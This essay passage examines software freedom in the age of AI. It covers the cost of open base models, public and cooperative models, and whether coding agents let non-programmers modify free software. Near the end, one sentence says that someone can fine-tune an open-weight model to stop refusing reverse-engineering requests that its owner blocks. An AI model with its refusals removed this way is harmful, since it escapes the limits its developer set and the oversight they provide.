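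A community could try to pay for its own base model. By the earlier estimate, the main training run for a model like the larger Apertus would cost about $9 million, or $90 each if 100,000 people split it, which is less than many people spend on a chatbot subscription in a year. But that figure leaves out other costs, and the members would have to pay again when the model became outdated. Hugging Face reports that interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average. Groups can also pool computers. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion weights on machines that contributors supplied across three continents. Each machine was a server with eight high-end chips, so people with only ordinary laptops could not have joined.

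### Does openness help the largest companies?

Because few organisations can pay for a base model, openness may mainly benefit those that can. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued this in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in Nature in November 2024. They agreed that outsiders can inspect, reuse and extend open models. But building and running large models also takes data, labour, computing power and development tools, and a few companies control most of these. Publishing weights does not redistribute these resources. It can strengthen the companies, which get free improvements from volunteers, train developers on their tools, and sell the computing that everyone else needs. The article also criticised companies for using the language of openness to argue against regulation.

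Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in 2023 that the company benefits when the industry standardises on its tools. PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for training models, began at Meta, and Meta recommends it for customising Muse Spark Open. For chip makers, free models are partly a way to advertise hardware. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 models in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company, and adapted many of them to their own chips, according to 华尔街见闻.

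A counterargument is that openness has also let newcomers overtake established firms. Longpre and colleagues found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40–60% of downloads before late 2022 and a marginal share by 2025. Open models also put pressure on prices. 凤凰网 reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which costs $4.40 per million output tokens, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which costs $50, in one test of web page design.

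This counts against the idea that openness protects the leading companies, but it is weaker evidence that openness spreads power. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14% of recent downloads. Longpre and colleagues also cite research in which closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Users have gained more suppliers and lower prices, but a small number of companies still decide whether to train a base model.

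David Siegel, a billionaire computer scientist, is more hopeful. In the 1980s his office at MIT was next to Stallman's, and he spent about two years arguing that companies should be allowed to keep their source code secret, before Stallman persuaded him otherwise. In a 2026 essay for Fortune, which Slashdot's *Former Richard Stallman Colleague Now Argues for Open AI Models Too* quotes at length, Siegel argues that software is a body of knowledge, which grows when people share it. He thinks open models can be useful without matching the largest closed ones. He wants public grants of computing power, corporate and philanthropic support for universities and nonprofits, and a rule that AI built with public money be open by default.

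Siegel also writes that viable open alternatives are "few and far between", which seems to conflict with current rankings. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows four closed models at the top of one index in September, followed by four open ones. But Mozilla also examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Siegel is right if he means models from which outsiders can learn how to build another, and this meaning fits his argument about knowledge better.

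Siegel and the Nature article disagree less than they first appear to, because both treat weights alone as insufficient. His proposals would give universities and nonprofits some of the computing power they lack, but would not stop large companies from selling access to a public model, as they already do with free software. Users would still benefit from having the public model if the company later raised its prices or closed the service.

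### Public and cooperative models

Public money has paid for base models, but not always for their successors. BigScience trained BLOOM in 2022 on a French public supercomputer, with a grant of computing time worth about €3 million and the help of more than a thousand researchers. The project then ended, and BLOOM soon fell far behind newer models. Switzerland's Apertus has a better chance of a successor because it comes from permanent institutions, but its users do not vote on what the next version should learn.

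Public support does not guarantee software freedom either. In 2025 South Korea chose five companies to build competitive national models. One was LG's research arm, whose licence for EXAONE 4.0 allows only research and education. A government can be satisfied with a model that makes the country less dependent on foreign suppliers, even if the licence restricts what citizens can do with it.

Smaller institutions can do a lot with narrower models. The National Library of Norway trains speech and language models on its collections and publishes the weights, so Norwegian speakers benefit from material that no private volunteer could have gathered. Several German states give their schools a shared chatbot, telli. Teachers can set up characters for their lessons without programming, but they choose language models from a list the authorities control.

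Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has built speech models under a licence meant to keep the recordings with the communities that supplied them. The licence conflicts with freedom 0, but it gives those communities a kind of collective control that Stallman's definition does not recognise. Many outsiders have more money and computing power than the speakers, who without the licence could end up paying a foreign company for a service built from their own voices.

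Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, cites this broadcaster, the Swiss consortium, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases with a model on their phones. "They own it," he writes of all three. This exaggerates the farmers' control, because although their model works without a signal, somebody else trained it and will decide which diseases the next version recognises.

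Cooperatives come closest to giving users a formal vote. Historians and archivists use Transkribus to train models that read old handwriting, by transcribing some pages and pressing a button. The service belongs to a European cooperative whose members, including archives, universities and private individuals, vote at its general assembly. But most users are not members, and even members normally cannot download the models they have trained. Llama users, by contrast, have a copy of the model but no vote. People who cannot program would benefit from having both, because a vote helps while the service is well run and they would still have a copy if it closed.

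### What say do people have in a public service?

Tang's argument for software freedom starts with the people who inherit a system and have to repair it. Tang worked on Apple's voice assistant Siri for six years and says the engineers cared deeply. They wanted Siri to understand a grandmother in Taipei, but she couldn't correct it herself or have someone outside Apple do it, which made Apple a kindly master in Pettit's terms.

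Tang proposes small local AI systems, each answerable to a particular community. The community should know who must respond when the system does harm, and should be able to refuse updates, fork the system, and retire it with a named successor. A model on someone's own laptop does not meet this standard if a company still decides when the model changes.

One example comes from Tang's family. Tang's father had been asking ChatGPT about his health, and it began to suggest fanciful treatments. The family gave him a local assistant in their group chat, where relatives see summaries of his questions. Tang and the creator of Redis are also working on a program that lets people label a model's answers as good or bad and then steers the model towards the good ones. Such steering usually changes the model's activations, h, to

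h + αv

where v is the average difference between the activations for good and bad answers, and α sets the strength of the change. Setting α to zero undoes it. People who cannot program could provide the labels. But Tang and a brother who also programs set up the family's assistant, so their father still relies on experts, although these are experts he knows and can question at dinner.

Tang also describes public services with far more participants. In 2024, Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people asking what to do about fraudulent advertisements with faked videos of celebrities. Thousands volunteered, and the organisers selected a representative group of 447. They met online in groups of about ten, while an AI system summarised the discussion and encouraged quiet members to speak. About 85% supported the main proposals, which included making platforms liable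 for losses from unsigned advertisements. Parliament passed a law within months, and the digital ministry later reported 96% fewer investment scam advertisements. Tang was the minister in charge and is not a neutral judge, but ordinary people clearly influenced the law.

Engaged California, a similar service run by the state, asked residents about recovery from the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires. About 8,000 people signed up, and the organisers heard from roughly 900 who had been directly affected. A later round is about AI and work.

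These services gave participants a say over scams and fire recovery. Tang gives no indication that they chose the AI system, wrote its instructions or could correct it during the discussion. This lack of control matters because a program that summarises a debate affects which ideas other people hear. Much of the software is free, so another city could run and change its own copy, but a participant who disliked a summary could only object to it.

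Similar assemblies could decide how a model itself should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model to follow them. Participants did not need to know how to program. Anthropic later adopted one principle from the exercise, about respect for people with disabilities, in its commercial models, and it alone decided whether to use the rest. A city that repeated the exercise with an open-weight model could deploy a version trained on all the chosen principles, and its residents could keep a copy.

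## Can AI agents use software freedom for people who cannot code?

The museum guide in Chania has a model that answers visitors in Cretan. She could also use a model to change other software, such as the free program that manages her group bookings. A coding agent combines a language model with a program that lets the model read files and run commands. The guide describes the change she wants, and the agent sends her request and the relevant source code to the model. The model replies with an edit or a command, which the agent carries out. The agent returns any error message to the model and repeats this until the changed program runs and passes its tests.

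Advocates of free software used to tell people who could not code to hire a programmer. By 2026, several writers were arguing that an AI agent could do the programmer's job at a price ordinary users can afford.

### A legal hack and a technical one

Stefano Maffulli, who led the Open Source Initiative while it wrote its AI definition, makes the boldest version of this argument in All Things Open's *AI is the final frontier of Copyleft*. He compares AI with Stallman's GNU General Public License (GPL) and writes that "Claude is more liberating than the GNU GPL." He calls the license a brilliant legal "hack" that freed the source code but not all the users. If a maintainer abandoned a program, users who could not code had to pay thousands of dollars for labour or study for years to fork it. Maffulli argues that AI is the technical counterpart of the GPL because these users can now tell an agent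 to modify the program.

Maffulli's examples do not quite support this. He mentions developers who took a weekend to rewrite Chardet, a program that detects how a text file encodes its characters. That shows how much time agents save programmers, but not that people who cannot code can do the same. An agent also needs source code to edit, and copyleft is one reason so much of it is available. He concedes in two postscripts that AI-written code may not last and that open source agents would be "a lot better".

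George London makes a similar argument in *AI Agents Could Make Free Software Matter Again*, based on an attempt to customise Sunsama, a task manager that runs on its developer's servers. London wanted a button on an iPhone that would turn a Twitter post into a Sunsama task with a sensible title and category. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, correctly interpreted the plan at once, but closed software obstructed almost every step.

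Sunsama had no official API, a way for other programs to give it instructions, although customers had been asking for one since December 2019. The agent could create tasks only because another customer, Robert Niimi, had figured out how Sunsama's internal interface works and published free software for using it. That software needed London's actual Sunsama password. Apple documented no way for a program to create the necessary iPhone shortcut, so London built it by hand and struggled with unexplained errors. The button now works, but it relies on six workarounds, including a small program that London has to host and an unofficial interface that Sunsama could change at any time.

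London estimates that Codex would have needed ten minutes if Sunsama and Apple's software had been free. That estimate leaves out the work of running a modified Sunsama on one's own server, including security updates and backups, which London elsewhere admits is a burden. The case shows how closed software obstructs an agent, but because London knows how to program, it is weak evidence of how a novice would have done. Someone who had never hosted a program might well have given up halfway.

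One reader of the essay expected companies to solve the problem themselves by selling access to a chatbot that customises their service on request. The company would run each change in a sealed-off area and spread the cost over all its subscribers. Customers might then get more of the changes they want, with less work, than users of free software do. On Pettit's account of freedom, however, the company would still be the doorkeeper, because it would decide which changes the chatbot may make and could later withdraw them.

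### What people who cannot program have done with agents

Individual successes are easy to find. Fortune (2026) reports that people with no programming background have used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman who built an app for managing school trips without expert help. ("Vibe coding" means building software by describing it to a model and judging the result by running it, without reading the code.) Working in Romanian, she wrote a specification, tested the app and got the tool to correct its bugs, though the tool made significant mistakes. In *Code for All* (2026), a hackathon participant who had never programmed finished a working web application alone, though it resembled an example from the workshop. People seldom publish their failures, so these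 stories cannot show how often such attempts succeed.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. It counts a session as a "verified success" if a model classified the user as having got what they wanted and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%. Counting partial successes, the figures are 89% and 88%. The 29% is probably not the success rate of people who cannot program, because a model also inferred each person's job from the session, and the other jobs include scientists and analysts, many of whom can program.

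Anthropic found a larger difference when it rated how well users understood their task. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Users can have this kind of knowledge without knowing how to program. Anthropic would count an accountant who has never used Python as an expert if she could tell the agent exactly which accounting rules a script must follow. The guide knows how her museum handles bookings, so she might do well with a booking program but badly with her network settings.

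*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) reports the nearest thing to a controlled test. In the experiment, 100 students in Zurich were asked to build or extend small web applications by writing to an agent, without seeing the code. Their results scored an average of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.55 when they added a feature to an existing application, the task closest to freedom 1. Students who knew more computer science scored higher (a correlation of 0.39), and so did better writers (0.29). Together, the two skills accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores.

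All the students had taken an introductory computing course, so complete beginners might have done worse. But the agent used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, and current models are much better. The average score is therefore out of date, and the advantage of knowing computer science may have changed too.

No published study seems to have had people who have never programmed use an agent to change an existing free program. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, found many sources about novices but could not report differences between novices and experts, because it recorded which audience each source addressed but did not compare the groups.

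It is also unclear how much harder it is for an agent to change an old program than to write a new one. Wouter Verhelst, a Debian developer, reports in *Agentic coding and Free Software* that an agent worked well on code that a model had written but made more mistakes with code written by people. Verhelst tried this only once or twice. Results are more encouraging on SWE-bench, a standard test in which models try to fix real problems reported in existing projects. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early Claude model solved 1.96% of the problems, while Claude 4.5 solved 74.2% by early 2026. But the people who reported those problems could usually describe a fault in technical terms, which the guide might find difficult.

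Some changes are easy to describe and check. An agent could help the musician whose free audio program would not open ".amb" files. It could search the source code for the list of accepted file extensions, add the missing one, rebuild the program, and fix most of the compiling errors that would have stopped her. She would only have to open a file to check the change. If the project refused the change, the agent could apply it again to each new version.

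Even so, many people may never ask an agent to change their software. *Conversational Customization of Productivity Systems* (2026) cites a study which found that the barriers to customising software were much the same after two decades, despite changes in technology. The design of a program can encourage people to adapt it or put them off. This gives some support to Mitchell's view that most people would rather not think about software at all, though asking an agent for a change is less work than learning to program.

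### Do agents still need the source code?

If the musician's audio program were proprietary, an agent would have only the executable to work from. Reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished product works without its maker's help, used to take experts months or years. Agents have greatly reduced the work involved.

The Zyxel XS1930 network switch, for example, comes with a proprietary operating system. Owners who wanted to replace it with OpenWrt, a free operating system for network equipment, used to have to modify the hardware. Gingerich (2026), in *My Keynote at SeaGL and LLM-gen-AI-assisted Reverse Engineering*, explains that a few developers used a language model to understand the file format in which the switch accepts new software. Any owner can now install OpenWrt through the switch's settings page in a couple of minutes, and can keep the switch secure after Zyxel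 stops supporting it. Neither requires an agent or programming skill.

Video games show the same trend on a larger scale. Hobbyists practise "matching decompilation", writing source code that compiles into exactly the same executable as the original game. They can then fix the game, modify it or move it to another machine. A moderately sized game used to take several contributors years. In October 2026 decomp.dev, a website for these projects, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. Its administrator wrote that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could speed up the process significantly "with the right guidance, human input, and code reviews" (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*).

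Decompilation suits agents especially well because a computer can compare each attempt with the original. Most other software projects have no such check. A group of developers set out to reimplement Adobe's and Microsoft's main programs as the free Craft suite. According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), they produced 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days, and at least 61% of their recorded changes listed an AI as co-author. Reading all that code at ten lines a minute would take more than two years of full-time work. The press complained of missing features and heavy memory use. The project shows how fast agents can write code, but not that a designer could rely on Craft instead of Photoshop.

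How much a user gains from having the source code now depends on what else an agent could work from:

| What the user wants to change | What an agent can work from | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A free program | The source code, its tests and the record of past changes | The change is too complicated, or the user misses a fault |
| A proprietary program on her computer | The executable and its visible behaviour | Licence terms against reverse engineering, or an update that breaks the change |
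| A device with locked software | A copy of that software, if she can get one | A check in the device that rejects modified versions |
| A service on a company's server | Its web pages and the messages it exchanges with her device | The company changes the interface or closes her account |

Agents help least with programs that run only on a company's server, because nobody outside the company can examine them. London's button works only as long as Sunsama tolerates it. Even when an agent rebuilds a program, the user may not be allowed to share the result. Koebler places AI-made clones in a "copyright grey zone", whereas a free licence clearly permits everyone to share changed copies.

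Sometimes nobody needs to change the program. An agent could write the musician a small converter that turns her ".amb" files into a type that the proprietary program accepts. She needs a documented file format for this, but not the program's source code. Agents therefore strengthen the 2006 manifesto's case for open formats and make it easier to act on.

### Code that nobody has read

A person who delegates a change has to judge whether the helper got it right. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who build software with AI, split equally among non-developers, novice developers and professionals. All three groups had a similar sense of the code's strengths and weaknesses. But about 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who said they never checked were non-developers. Non-developers know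 the code may be wrong but have little means of checking it.

Running a program does not reveal all its faults. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems build four web applications each and then change them in several steps. They found 23 kinds of failure in programs that seemed to work. An image gallery saved a user's favourites by their position on the page, so after a reload the favourites could be different pictures. A scheduling program allowed each speaker only one slot. When a later request let several speakers share a slot, all three systems dropped the original rule without a warning. If the guide asked for a limit of one school group per hour and later asked to change how guides share tours, the agent could drop the limit in the same way, and she might not find out until two groups arrived together.

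Vir and colleagues also offer a partial solution that does not require reading code. The user clicks on parts of the program's screen to state what should happen, for example that pressing "Book" must change the number of free places and that the new number must remain after a reload. Their tool then checks every path through the code. It caught all 30 faults the researchers had planted, while the best model caught at most 26. But only 11 of the 23 failures observed earlier were of a kind that users can express this way, and the researchers have not yet shown that ordinary users can write such rules correctly.

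Security is harder still, because a program can leak customers' data without changing anything on the screen. Anil Dash, a technologist who has long worked on tools to help people write software, warns in *Vibe Coding* (2025) that many users of AI coding tools "won't even know when the output is insecure". Advocates of agents reply that people also write bad code. Verhelst points out that most software is only "mostly correct", and that this is good enough for many purposes. This is fair, but a program that an agent wrote for the guide last night has not had the years of use that let people find faults in a popular free program.

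The danger therefore depends on what the program does. Dash thinks security seldom matters much for a small script that is run once and never connected to the internet. A booking program that stores schoolchildren's names online carries more risk. Gingerich makes a similar distinction. On the Zyxel switch, AI only helped developers understand one file format, and people wrote and reviewed the software that owners install. In many other reverse-engineering projects, a model also wrote the replacement software, with little or no human review. The guide would be safer asking for one small change to an established free program than for a whole new program, but she can do that only if someone keeps maintaining the established one.

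### Who will maintain the programs?

Many maintainers earn little or nothing directly from free software. Visitors to a project's website may buy an additional product, hire its author or report a bug. An agent can install and use the program without the user visiting the website or learning the program's name.

Koren and colleagues built an economic model of this problem. In simplified form, a maintainer's income is

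income = r × n × (1 − s)

where n is the number of users, s is the share who reach the program only through an agent, and r is what the maintainer earns from each direct user. Suppose agents attract 20% more users, but half of all users now go through an agent. Income falls to 1.2 × 0.5, or 60% of what it was. Agents also make it cheaper to write software, but in the model's main case income falls faster than costs. Fewer developers then share their work, the average quality of shared programs drops, and users can end up worse off even though the agents have improved.

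In this model, the result is better if only professional programmers use agents. Costs still fall, ordinary users still visit the projects directly, and more developers share their work. Agent use by everyone else, which Maffulli and London welcome, therefore causes the damage.

As evidence, Koren and colleagues cite Tailwind, a popular free toolkit for styling web pages. Its use has grown, but its creator reported in January 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. London adds that the company had just laid off 75% of its engineering team. Tailwind depended heavily on its website to sell products, so it may be an extreme case. Projects that rely on grants, company salaries or volunteers' enjoyment would lose less money. In the model, each program also has a single developer, which leaves out much of what holds large projects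 together.

Some maintainers get too much attention of the wrong kind. From 2019, the maintainer of curl, a program that many other programs use to transfer data, paid people more than $100,000 for reporting 87 confirmed security faults. He ended the payments in January 2026, after the share of valid reports had fallen from above 15% to below 5%, as *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) recounts. He blamed both AI-generated reports and poorer reports by people. The game hobbyists' administrator had a related complaint about "hostile forks", in which someone took a community's unfinished work, had an AI finish it and contributed almost nothing back.

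Verhelst fears that free software will lose its sponsors. Many companies support projects to improve programs they use at no charge. If they can generate the code they need, they have less reason to deal with a community. Verhelst's own experience makes this plausible. Verhelst used an agent to complete a side project in about a week of evenings and breaks, when coding it by hand would have taken months of full-time work. But Verhelst guided the agent closely and drew on long experience, so a company would still need skilled staff. It would also have to maintain the generated code alone, while the users of a shared program can divide that work.

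Several projects have responded by restricting or banning contributions made with AI. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created Ruby on Rails, a widely used toolkit for building websites, objects to this in *Let the agents democratize open source* (2026). He argues that the movement spent decades fighting for everyone's right to change software, and that some programmers now want to keep that right for themselves, like a guild protecting its members' privileges. He accepts that agents make mistakes and that "slop is a problem", but thinks the gain for ordinary users matters more.

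Heinemeier Hansson's argument confuses the right to change software with a right to have the change accepted, which free licences have never granted. The licence lets the guide change her own copy of the booking program and publish the result, so a ban on AI contributions leaves her with all four freedoms. However, she has to keep reapplying the change to new versions herself, and other museums are less likely to hear of it. His point about projects that turn people away with contempt is stronger.

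The Software Freedom Conservancy's *LLM-Backed Generative AI Recommendations Published By SFC* (2026) takes a middle position. It supports projects that ban AI contributions but asks them to refuse these contributions gently and to welcome the contributor. It asks contributors to disclose which AI system they used, spend substantial time reviewing its output, and understand their contribution in depth. It also asks them to submit unreviewed code only where a project has set aside a place for it.

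The guide could hardly meet these conditions, because she cannot review code. She could still send the project a clear description of what her museum needs and how to tell whether a change works, and let a maintainer decide what to do. The Conservancy also wants contributors to archive their instructions to the agent as if they were part of the source code. This might help people like her, who could read the instructions and perhaps learn what a change was meant to do.

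### Making free software with a nonfree agent

The best-known agents are proprietary and rely on models that run on their developers' servers, so by Stallman's definition the guide is using SaaSS whenever one of these agents changes a program for her. Dash worries that once people depend on such tools, the companies behind them could refuse to help build anything that threatened their own power. A reader of London's essay similarly objected that users would exchange dependence on a software company for dependence on models and platforms.

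Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy defends limited use of proprietary software in *Ethical and Moral Considerations in Proprietary Software Usage* (2026). He argues that writing a proprietary program harms everyone who uses it, while using one harms mainly the user, if she does not encourage others to use it. He thinks using one can even be a duty if it lets many people avoid proprietary software later.

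He supports this with the history of GNU. Stallman wrote GNU Emacs to run on existing proprietary systems and had it working in less than a year. Kühn estimates that starting with a small system of his own and building everything else on top of it would have taken three to five people about ten years. The GNU developers then used proprietary compilers to build their own free one. Kühn says the whole community ran partly proprietary systems for at least 15 years. The Conservancy's recommendations agree, calling such use "an appropriate strategic compromise" when it can greatly speed up improvements to free software.

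The comparison fits OpenWrt's developers well. They used AI to free a device, and nobody who owns one has to use AI again. It fits the guide less well. Once the GNU compiler worked, programmers could develop it further without the proprietary one, but the guide will need an agent for every further change. Kühn is also concerned with developers who produce software for other people. If the guide keeps her change to herself, nobody else gains freedom from it.

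She is still less dependent on the agent's owner than London is on Sunsama. The changed program is on her computer, its source code is readable, and it keeps working if she cancels her subscription. She can give the same files to a rival company's agent or to a human programmer. She needs a capable agent, but she can switch to another unless they all refuse the same request or raise their prices together.

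### What an open-weight agent adds

A user can replace both the program and the model in a proprietary agent. Free programs such as OpenCode read files and run commands, and they can send requests to an open-weight model. Verhelst notes that this combination already exists, although the free models may be somewhat behind proprietary ones.

The best open-weight models score close to the best closed ones on general tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored within three points of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 on the index that Willison reported in October. The difference in coding may be larger than this general index shows.

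Such a difference would matter more to someone who cannot read code. Suppose an open-weight model completes 65% of its coding tasks and a closed one completes 85%, but the open model costs a tenth as much. The open model then fails more than twice as often. A programmer could make up for this by running it twice and keeping whichever result works. If the two attempts failed independently, at least one would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.35²), at a fifth of the closed model's price. In practice the same model tends to fail at the same tasks, so the gain would be smaller. The guide would also have to recognise the good result, which she can do if the change is visible on the screen. If the fault doesn't show, she may pick the wrong version, and paying more for a better model is the safer choice.

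A better model does not remove silent faults, however. In the *FlowCheck* experiment, the closed Claude Opus 4.7 and the open-weight DeepSeek V3 both produced the gallery with the wrong favourites and left out the rule about speakers. DeepSeek made some mistakes that Claude avoided, but it was a much older model, so Vir and colleagues' results are weak evidence about open and closed models in general.

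Open weights mainly protect the guide against losing her agent, because she can take the same model to another host. Suppose the musician asks an agent to examine her proprietary audio program, but the agent's owner blocks all reverse engineering. If the model is open-weight, someone can fine-tune it to stop refusing. If it is also small enough to run on her own computer, she can let it read private files without sending them to anyone, but a model of that size will make more mistakes than Kimi or Opus.

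An agent can also help people change a model. The technical steps that made fine-tuning hard for the guide are ordinary tasks for a coding agent. The agent could also run her test questions on the old and new versions. It would need the model's weights, or a company's permission to fine-tune them. She would still have to collect the Cretan examples and decide whether the answers sounded right.
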